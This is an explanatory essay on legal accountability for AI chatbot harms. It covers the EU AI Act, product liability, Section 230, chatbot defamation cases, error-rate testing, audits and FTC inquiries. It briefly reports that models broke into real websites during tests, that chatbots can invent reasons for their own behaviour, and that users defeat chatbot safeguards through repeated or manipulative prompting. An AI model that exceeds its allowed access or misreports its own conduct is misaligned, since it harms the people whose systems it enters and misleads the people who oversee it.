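The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, so a regulator can act without first settling who caused a harm. A company is a "provider" if it develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The model and the application built on it can have different providers, each with its own duties, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

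Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request
- tell application builders what the model can do and where its limits are
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

These duties help others to find faults, but they do not require the model to give true or balanced answers.

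Developers of the largest models have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk". The legal definition, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, covers foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale through the value chain. The law presumes that a model is capable of posing such risks if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

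The definition is wide enough to cover all four harms, because privacy and equal treatment are fundamental rights, and polarisation and mass misinformation can affect a whole society. Whether it covers them in practice depends largely on which risks a developer decides to examine.

### How far the code of practice covers the four harms

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. It is separate from the later code on marking AI content. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

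The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers large campaigns to distort what people believe, so it includes some disinformation and some deliberate polarisation. An unintentional error about a postal voting deadline would not count, even if it reached a million people.

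Surveillance, group bias and political slant are not on the list. Signatories must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and society, and a developer could examine these three as part of that search. But the developer sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, although it must do so in advance. Outsiders often cannot check the result, because signatories don't have to publish even a summary of their risk reports except in limited circumstances.

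The transparency chapter probably helps more with everyday errors. A builder can ask for information it needs to understand a model's limits, and a signatory must normally answer within 14 days. For example, the publisher's contractor could ask how often the model misreports dates, though the developer may never have measured that.

Signing does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only official harmonised standards give a company a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

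### When a builder or deployer takes on a provider's duties

A builder can retrain a model without becoming its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for becoming the provider at one third of the computing power used for the original training, and few builders will reach it.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects bias. Phan and colleagues made a small model much more balanced with only about 1,000 prompts, a tiny amount compared with its original training. Somebody could presumably make a model more slanted with as little retraining. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that below the threshold, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, even though the retrained model can have different biases. The law firm infers that the original developer stays responsible for changes it did not make, unless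 the other company sells the model under its own name. Holding the original developer responsible would be hard to defend on any of the four grounds, since it may not know about the change.

The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a builder, deployer or importer becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on the system, changes it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The last condition covers a company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants.

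The original provider then loses its duties for that system, but has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, a list of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in a usage policy may therefore be enough to avoid the duty, and a new provider that ignores that sentence will know less about the system than it should when using it to reject people.

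The AI Act classes an election chatbot as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote. That covers a party's persuasion bot but not a tool that only gives deadlines. A newspaper chatbot that recommends parties is a less clear case, and its publisher would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

### The amended timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. The high-risk rules now start later, but most of the others kept their dates:

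| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans, including several on surveillance |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including notices that people are dealing with AI; fines for model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material; marking by systems already on the market |
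| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and influencing elections |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Recruitment and similar uses have a 16-month delay because the standards companies need to comply with the rules were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had finished only one of them. Until December 2027, people rejected by a biased hiring tool have to rely on older anti-discrimination laws.

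The regulation also strengthened some rules. It widened companies' right to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test models and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the full rate, these penalties would exceed a maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05).

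### What the new Product Liability Directive leaves out

The AI Act punishes companies but does not compensate victims. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, victims can claim compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely.

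The directive deals well with harm to which several companies contributed. If a defective model makes a whole product defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the model's developer or the product's manufacturer, and the two companies can argue afterwards over how to split it. Neither can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. Its introduction expressly excludes privacy infringements and discrimination, so surveillance and group bias are not covered by themselves. Polarisation causes none of these kinds of damage. Misinformation can qualify only if it leads to one of them, for example when a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose and someone is injured by taking it, so Lena's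 lost vote is not covered.

Liability is uncertain even in the drug dose example. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The EU's new product liability directive still excludes pure information. But a chatbot is software that produces the advice, so a claim is more promising than it was against the newspaper, though the courts will have to decide.

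The Commission also proposed a directive that would have made carelessness easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims of the other harms must therefore use data protection, discrimination and defamation law.

### Section 230 and chatbots

In the United States, a company sued over a chatbot's answer might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) describes it as the 1996 statute that shields companies from liability over comments, advertisements, pictures and videos on their platforms. The protection covers only information from somebody else, so a company cannot use it for information that it is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

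A search engine that lists another site's page therefore has a much stronger defence than a chatbot that writes a false sentence found on no page. The chatbot's developer built the system that produced the sentence, and neither the user nor the people who wrote the training text chose it. Developers could argue that a model only recombines what other people wrote and responds to a user's request, but the exclusion of information a company helps to create still seems to fit such cases well.

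Courts have been narrowing legal protection for older platforms, though not consistently. A California judge tentatively let the state pursue claims that TikTok's design is addictive. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* discusses a case in which another court dismissed negligence and design claims because they all rested on material that a third party had created.

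In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 is only a defence against liability and does not prevent a lawsuit. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, object that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases before the costs mount. That matters more to a small publisher than to Google, since a year of legal fees could force the small publisher to settle a case it would have won.

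### When a chatbot defames someone

Defamation cases have so far tested developers' responsibility for false answers most directly. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had invented an accusation against Mark Walters, a radio host, but the journalist who received it did not believe it. OpenAI had warned users that answers could be wrong, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at the company knew this answer would probably be false.

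The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google, partly because he complained first. He wrote to Google's legal department twice in the summer of 2025. He says that over the next two months, its AI falsely accused him of sexual assault, a criminal record and taking part in the attack on the Capitol. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss the case. Starbuck accepts for now that he is a public figure, so he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Adams held that ignored complaints could help prove this.

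Other parts of his case are weak. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI sent falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately biased it against him. His source for both claims is the AI itself. Chatbots do not normally have access to records of other users' conversations, and they can invent reasons for their own behaviour. Adams let the claims proceed because a Delaware complaint only has to describe something possible. The ruling does not decide whether Section 230 protects Google or whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google did not raise the first issue among its three arguments and conceded the second for this motion only.

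*Wolf River Electric v. Google* may be a better test of the harm to ordinary businesses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google wrongly told them that the state had sued the company. A private company usually has to prove only carelessness, and cancelled contracts are much better evidence of damage than a chatbot's own account of who saw its output.

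A German court has gone further than any of these. In May 2026, the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews from falsely claiming that two publishers were running a fraud scheme. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Some of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages, so the publishers could not have sued whoever wrote those pages, and nobody would have been responsible if Google were not. The court closed this gap by basing responsibility on who offered and controlled the feature. The order is provisional, and Google told reporters that it would appeal, according to Security Management.

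Defamation law protects only people and organisations whose reputations are damaged by a false statement. It doesn't cover a wrong election deadline, which can harm thousands of voters without defaming any of them.

### American product liability

American product liability law has a similar limit. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but said aeronautical charts were different because pilots use them more like instruments. A chatbot resembles the book when it explains a political party's history, but it is closer to the chart when it tells someone exactly what to do.

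In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses. She let a mother's lawsuit proceed over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, and treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that the defendants had claimed constitutional protection for the chatbots' output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the distinction.

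In a newer case over ordinary false answers, a man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. His claim involves a physical injury, as most successful product cases do. Someone whose only harm was to their vote or privacy would struggle to find a comparable precedent.

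### The election chatbot, fault by fault

Suppose Lena also tells the publisher's chatbot that she wants lower rents and asks about a local candidate, Martin Weber. The chatbot says a court convicted Weber of fraud, although the article it found reports that the court acquitted him. It then gives four arguments for his opponent's rent policy and one for Weber's. It also stores Lena's views with her email address.

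| Fault | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who probably answers for it in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | Contractor, by using the election office's website | Nobody, as far as Lena is concerned |
| False conviction | Contractor, by checking claims against the cited article | Publisher, to Weber |
| Slanted arguments | Model developer and contractor, by testing paired questions | Usually nobody |
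| Stored views | Publisher and contractor, by not storing them | Publisher, and perhaps the contractor |

The publisher appears most often in the last column because the chatbot carries its name. Although it wrote none of the code, it is probably the system's provider under the AI Act as well as its deployer, because it had the system developed and offers it under its own name. It must therefore make sure readers know they are talking to AI. Neither that duty nor the model developer's documentation duties give Lena a claim for the wrong deadline. The publisher may be able to recover its own losses from the contractor, and the contractor from the search company, if their contracts required current information.

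Weber can demand a correction from the publisher. The Munich ruling helps him, but it relied on Google's sole control of the technology, and here four companies share that control. The publisher could reasonably defend the first wrong answer, but it would struggle to defend repeating it after Weber complains. He might also sue the model developer, whose model turned an acquittal into a conviction, though a court would have to accept that the developer also published the statement.

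The slant is the hardest fault to challenge in court, because Lena lost no money and no general law entitles her to equal arguments from a newspaper. Press freedom is a good reason not to create such a right. A newspaper may openly support Weber's opponent, but it should not present a one-sided answer as neutral advice. It could check for this by running paired tests before the election.

Lena's best claim is about her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives political opinions special protection, so the publisher would normally need her explicit consent to store them. She can claim compensation, including for distress, from any company responsible for the violation. The model developer usually processes her messages on the publisher's behalf. But Brown notes that a developer that also uses customers' data to improve its products may become a "controller", fully responsible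 for that use.

In the United States, Weber would face the same actual malice test as Starbuck. The publisher might invoke Section 230 and argue that the model developer created the false sentence. But the contractor wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose its sources on the publisher's behalf, so a court could find that the publisher helped create the sentence. The search company has the best defence, because it only delivered someone else's article. Lena would have weaker privacy rights in most states, and again no obvious claim over the deadline.

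### If anyone can download the model

The contractor could instead download an open model, retrain it a little and run it on its own servers. The model's developer would then no longer receive Lena's messages, so it could not notice or correct the wrong answers. If the retraining caused the slant, only the contractor could have prevented it.

Before the release, the developer could still have tested the model for slant, published the results and described uses for which the model was too unreliable. These duties are more important for open models, because the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. But outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly, and the contractor can fix a fault without waiting for the developer.

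EU law exempts such developers from writing documentation for regulators and for those who build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk or they make money from it, for example by charging for commercial use. The Product Liability Directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects.

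Most of the burden therefore moves to the contractor and the publisher. That is fair where the contractor changed the model, since it knew about the change and could have tested the result. It is less fair where the fault was in the original model, because a small contractor may have no practical way to find it and the exemption allows the developer to tell the contractor nothing. Large companies that release open models for strategic reasons, such as weakening a competitor, could easily afford to document them.

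### Whether companies shift blame to users

Critics say that AI companies blame their users for harms the companies should have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person who takes the blame a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that this person protects the technology and its makers rather than the driver. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum complained that software companies keep ownership rights while disclaiming responsibility for faults.

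In recent lawsuits, AI companies have placed some of the responsibility on users. In Munich, Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answers themselves, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. In Delaware, Google pointed to its warnings and suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the AI's supposed confession of bias. After 16-year-old Adam Raine killed himself, OpenAI told a court that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies accountable.

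These examples show how companies defend themselves in court, where lawyers use every argument they have, so they are weaker evidence of how the companies design their products. The argument about users is also sometimes correct. Someone can keep trying prompts until a chatbot insults a politician, then publish the result as news. Adams could not yet tell how many of the accusations against Starbuck had reached anyone else, so Google's suspicion is not absurd.

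Whether it is fair to rely on the user depends on what the user could reasonably have done. Lena could have checked the deadline on the election office's website, but then she would not have needed the chatbot. A general warning that answers may be wrong does not help her work out which answer to doubt. The Munich court made a similar point when it compared AI Overviews to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. A specific warning, such as "this deadline comes from a page last updated in 2022", is more useful.

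A company can also foresee much of what it calls misuse. Teenagers will confide in chatbots, and voters in a hurry will press for a recommendation after a refusal. A developer should design for these people, just as a carmaker designs for drivers who brake too late. It has a much better excuse when someone deliberately defeats a safeguard that works with ordinary users, but that excuse no longer applies once the developer knows of the method and could block it.

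## Checking systems after release and correcting harm

Teenagers who confide in a chatbot and voters who press it for a recommendation mostly start using it after launch, when the developer's first round of tests is over. A system can also get worse even if nobody modifies it, because a law or a web page has changed. The publisher whose chatbot gave Lena the old deadline therefore has to keep checking it for as long as it runs.

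### Choosing what to measure

Each harm needs its own measure, since a chatbot can improve on one while getting worse on another.

| Harm | A usable measure | How soon it gives a result |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Conversations kept past their deletion date; accounts that look up unusually many people | At once, from system logs |
| Group bias | Gaps between groups in selection or error rates | Hours for paired tests, months for real outcomes |
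| Political slant | Differences in help and accuracy between paired requests | Hours |
| Polarisation | Distance or hostility between camps, compared with similar people who don't use the system | Weeks or months, from surveys |
| Misinformation | Share of wrong answers to questions with an official answer | Hours, so daily before an election |

The publisher should decide in advance which results would make it delay a release or switch off a feature. Otherwise the people who want to launch will be tempted to explain away a bad result. It should also set a separate limit for errors about voting deadlines, because an overall error rate of 1% could include a much higher rate on the most important questions.

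### Testing before every change

Editing a system prompt to make a chatbot friendlier may also make it more willing to accept a false premise. The publisher should therefore run all its tests, not only those for the behaviour it meant to change, before each change to the model, the prompt or the search index. It also needs its suppliers to warn it before they replace a model.

Detecting a small change in a system's error rate can take thousands of test questions. Suppose the old version gets 2% of answers wrong and the new one 3%. With 200 questions, the publisher would expect four errors from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need about 3,800 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number.

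A cautious publisher then releases the new version to 1% of readers and keeps the old one ready to restore. This limits the damage from a common fault, but a rare one may not show up until everyone has the new version.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

If the publisher asks n questions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. Call that rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is:

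(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

A system that passes 100 tests without an error could still have an error rate of up to 3%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 error-free tests, or about 4,700 tests if one produces an error. If the 402 error-free answers that States United collected were independent, they would support an upper limit of about 0.75% on the error rate.

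When a test does find errors, the 95% margin on either side of the measured share p is approximately:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In NewsGuard's audit of 168 answers, 48% cited partisan sites posing as local news. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the result is compatible with any rate from 40% to 56%. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers. The margin accounts for chance variation but not for the effect of NewsGuard's choice of topics.

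### Repeated questions and developer interfaces

Both formulas assume that every test adds new information. Suppose a tester asks the chatbot for the registration deadline in 30 counties, 100 times each, and gets 3,000 correct answers. If the chatbot nearly always repeats its answer for a given county, the tester has in effect run only 30 tests. Up to 10% of all counties could then still have a wrong date, whereas 3,000 independent tests would have put the error rate below 0.1%.

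Similar questions cause a milder version of the same problem. If answers come in clusters of m related ones, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers in a cluster are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If NewsGuard put the same 24 questions to all seven chatbots, m is 7. With a hypothetical ρ of 0.3, the 168 answers give as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to 13.

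Even 3,000 answers without problems from a developer interface may be weak evidence of how the consumer app behaves, because the app can have its own system prompt, web search, memory and safeguards. A tester can put the same few hundred questions through both. If the results differ noticeably, any claim about the app needs to be based on tests in the app.

### Sampling live use

Prepared tests contain only questions someone thought of, so the publisher also needs to check a random sample of real conversations. If 1% of conversations concern voting, a sample of 10,000 will include about 100 of them, and even if all 100 answers were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. Software can pick out voting conversations for reviewers to read. It will miss some, probably the oddly worded ones where mistakes are more likely, so reviewers should also read a few of the conversations it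 didn't select.

Reading real conversations intrudes on the people who wrote them, so the publisher should keep the sample only briefly and record nothing except each conversation's topic and grade.

### Complaints, investigation and correction

Complaints reveal faults that testers did not anticipate, but far fewer people complain than are harmed. If one in 500 misled readers complains, four complaints imply about 2,000 misled readers. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works.

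The complaint form has to be open to people who don't use the product, such as Martin Weber, the candidate whom the chatbot falsely called a convicted fraudster. It should record the exact question and answer, the time and the version of the system. Staff should handle the most urgent complaints first, because an error about a Friday deadline can't wait until next week's meeting.

After reproducing the fault and isolating its cause, an investigator needs to find out when the error began and how many people received it. This is impossible if the company deletes all its records within a day. The company could instead keep a short record of each answer's topic, source pages and system version, without the conversation or the reader's name. It could then count the people affected, although it would have no way to contact them.

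The first correction can be crude, such as blocking the outdated page while the publisher works on a lasting repair. Afterwards, the publisher should make public what went wrong, how long the fault lasted, how many people it affected and which tests the system still fails. Reporting faults can make a company look worse than a competitor that never checked for them, which gives companies a reason not to do it.

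### What the largest companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what big companies say in public about the risks of AI. The researchers, who also ran the survey of 272 experts, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They searched company websites and collected every company's annual report, for a total of 539 documents. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 risks, and a person checked the result for every company and risk.

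Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a range of 54% to 70%. Each randomly chosen company stands for nine in that estimate, and the published figures imply that 65 of them acknowledged nothing: 32 + 9 × 65 = 617 out of 1,000. The risks closest to the four harms did unevenly:

| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) |
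|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 12% | 3.9% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 4% | 1.3% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 0% | 0% |

None of the 200 companies mentioned loss of consensus reality, the category closest to polarisation. Companies acknowledged discrimination most often, including 11 of the 13 general-purpose model developers among the largest 100. But overall, the companies that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it than other companies.

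This evidence shows only what companies disclose. A company may test for bias without reporting it, or publish a statement about fairness without doing any tests. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming any risk. Companies rarely linked a measure to a particular risk, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is the right one.

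The study also misses some disclosure. Its sample included only listed companies, so OpenAI and Anthropic were not in it. The researchers left out documents about individual models, where developers often publish bias tests. They emailed companies to invite corrections, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. Most of the documents date from 2025.

Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of risks, with additions for their sector and role, and to state which measure addresses which risk. They cite evidence from climate reporting: when Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European competitors. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because political slant can't be measured in a unit like tonnes of emissions.

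### Who should do the checking

Disclosure is worth more if someone other than the company has checked it. The possible checkers have different weaknesses:

| Checker | Access | Independence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Widest, including logs and unreleased models | Weak, because managers can overrule it | Wants to find faults before the public does, but may come under pressure not to delay a launch |
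| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited, because the client chooses and pays | Needs a reputation for accuracy, but also wants the next contract |
| Regulator | Can often compel documents and testimony | Independent of the company, but not always of the government | Answers to the law and to political priorities |
| Independent researchers | Often only the public product | Strong, unless they need the company's money or permission | Gain most from publishing a striking result |

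Unlike outside researchers or paid auditors, a company's internal team can test every change before release. Outside researchers are the most likely of the three to publish an unwelcome result, but they may find a fault months late and be unable to explain it. A paid auditor can offer some of the advantages of both if its contract lets it choose its own tests and publish the findings without the client's approval. Auditors would have less incentive to please the client if they were paid from a common fund and a third party assigned them to companies.

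Regulators' independence also needs protection. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the American government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers and the public may then suspect the centre of favouring companies on good terms with the White House over those on bad terms.

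### The White House deadlines

In December 2026 the White House announced dates for commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made in a September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

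The five commitments are voluntary and do not include publishing what an auditor finds. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The controls seem to be aimed at a problem other than bias or misinformation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described their purpose as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a reasonable priority after a year in which models broke into real websites during tests, but an auditor could confirm that a company had met it without checking for wrong voting dates or biased hiring.

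The accord could still help with the four harms, because a company that already has an internal team and an auditor can fairly cheaply have them check for bias or inaccuracy too. Whether any company will do so depends on the contracts it signs this month.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand evidence that no voluntary auditor would get. It says that in September 2025 it ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The questions covered monitoring both before and after release (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, 2025) and how the companies handle complaints (DLA Piper, 2025).

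A second inquiry, into possible violations of consumer protection law, began in summer 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies received such demands too.

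The request for marketing materials matters most for the four harms. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its own tests showed. For example, a developer that has run only 200 tests, all without an error, doesn't have enough evidence to advertise an error rate below 0.1%. This power is of little use against a company that makes no promises, unless its practices are unfair.

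The inquiry also shows how one check on AI developers can hinder another. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it extends to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The FTC may have good reason to ask what METR saw, but its questions may make other evaluators more cautious about what they write down.

Anthropic has warned investors that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. It has some reason for concern. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Department of War, are both vice chairs of the task force that agreed the White House deadlines. But the FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI, so its inquiry is not aimed at Anthropic alone.

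### Putting things right for the people affected

Fixing a system protects its next users and does nothing for the last ones. What the earlier users need depends on the harm.

The publisher has to delete Lena's messages and the profile of her political views that it drew from them, and make sure that the contractor deletes its copies. If a campaign has already received her views, the publisher should tell Lena and ask the campaign to delete them too. She may want a copy before the records are deleted, because they could be her only evidence if she claims compensation.

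People rejected by a biased system need a new decision. Suppose the logistics company discovers that its hiring tool wrongly penalised career breaks and so rejected 2,000 applicants. If it reviews only the applicants who ask, and 5% ask, 1,900 stay rejected because of a fault the company knows about. It should reconsider all 2,000 without waiting for requests. Where it has already filled the jobs, it can offer an interview for the next vacancy or pay compensation.

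Weber needs a correction that reaches the people who read the accusation. The publisher can show it to them in the chatbot, starting with his acquittal rather than the false claim. The publisher should also tell Weber how many readers saw the accusation and when. The company's logs can supply an actual count, which Robby Starbuck lacked when he sued Google.

The publisher needs to tell readers who received the old postal voting deadline about the error while they can still act. If it finds the error two days before the real deadline, a message can give them time to vote by post, but a week later it can only tell them how to vote in person. If the publisher no longer knows who asked, it can put a notice in the chatbot and on its front page. It should be more careful with sensitive subjects, since an email about "your question on HIV medication" could reveal the question to anyone who shares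 the inbox.

### Why a trained model cannot simply forget

Lena's record is easy to delete from a database because it is stored in a known place, but a language model doesn't store each fact in one place. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and each of them helps to produce many different answers. If a model had learned from its training text that Weber was a fraudster, no single number would contain that claim, and changing the numbers that contribute to it could also make the model's answers about his real career less accurate.

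The surest method is to remove every version of the claim from the training text and train the model again. Retraining a large model for each complaint is far too expensive, though, and the developer might overlook a paraphrase or a translation. Training the existing model a little further, so that it stops making the claim, is much cheaper but may only suppress the claim. The model might still repeat it in another language, or in answer to a question such as "Which local candidates have a criminal record?"

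A filter that blocks the claim in finished answers works immediately, but it can also block accurate reports of the acquittal or answers about another Martin Weber. People who have downloaded the model can also run it without the filter.

Tests can't fully prove that a model will no longer repeat a claim. If 300 varied questions fail to draw it out, up to 1% of similar questions might still do so. In Weber's case, there may be nothing to remove from the model, because the chatbot misread an article it had just found.

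### Why nobody can claim for polarisation

Polarisation shows up only in averages, whereas Lena, Weber and the rejected applicants can each point to something that happened to them. Suppose a feed makes people 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, about the effect that Piccardi and colleagues measured on X. Suppose also that each person's feelings normally vary by about 10 degrees from week to week. With 1,000 people using the feed and 1,000 others for comparison, the effect would be more than five times its standard error, so it would be hard to dismiss as chance. But no individual user could show that the feed, rather than a bad week of news, had changed their feelings.

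Many users would not want to complain either, because people who have come to despise the other party usually think their contempt is deserved. The harm falls largely on others, such as a local official who receives threats or a town that can no longer agree on a budget, and they are even less likely to be able to trace it to one company's product.

Checking procedures similarly neglect wider harms. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) distinguish harms to individuals, groups and whole societies, and argue that audits and impact assessments concentrate on individuals. The paper is mainly about mining, labour and energy use, but its list of harms to society includes eroded trust in political institutions.

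Compensation is therefore the wrong remedy for polarisation. The company can instead change the ranking or the model for everyone and measure whether the gap between opposing camps narrows. A regulator that could order such a change would need good evidence of the average effect but would not have to find a victim. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the European Commission some power of this kind over the largest platforms.
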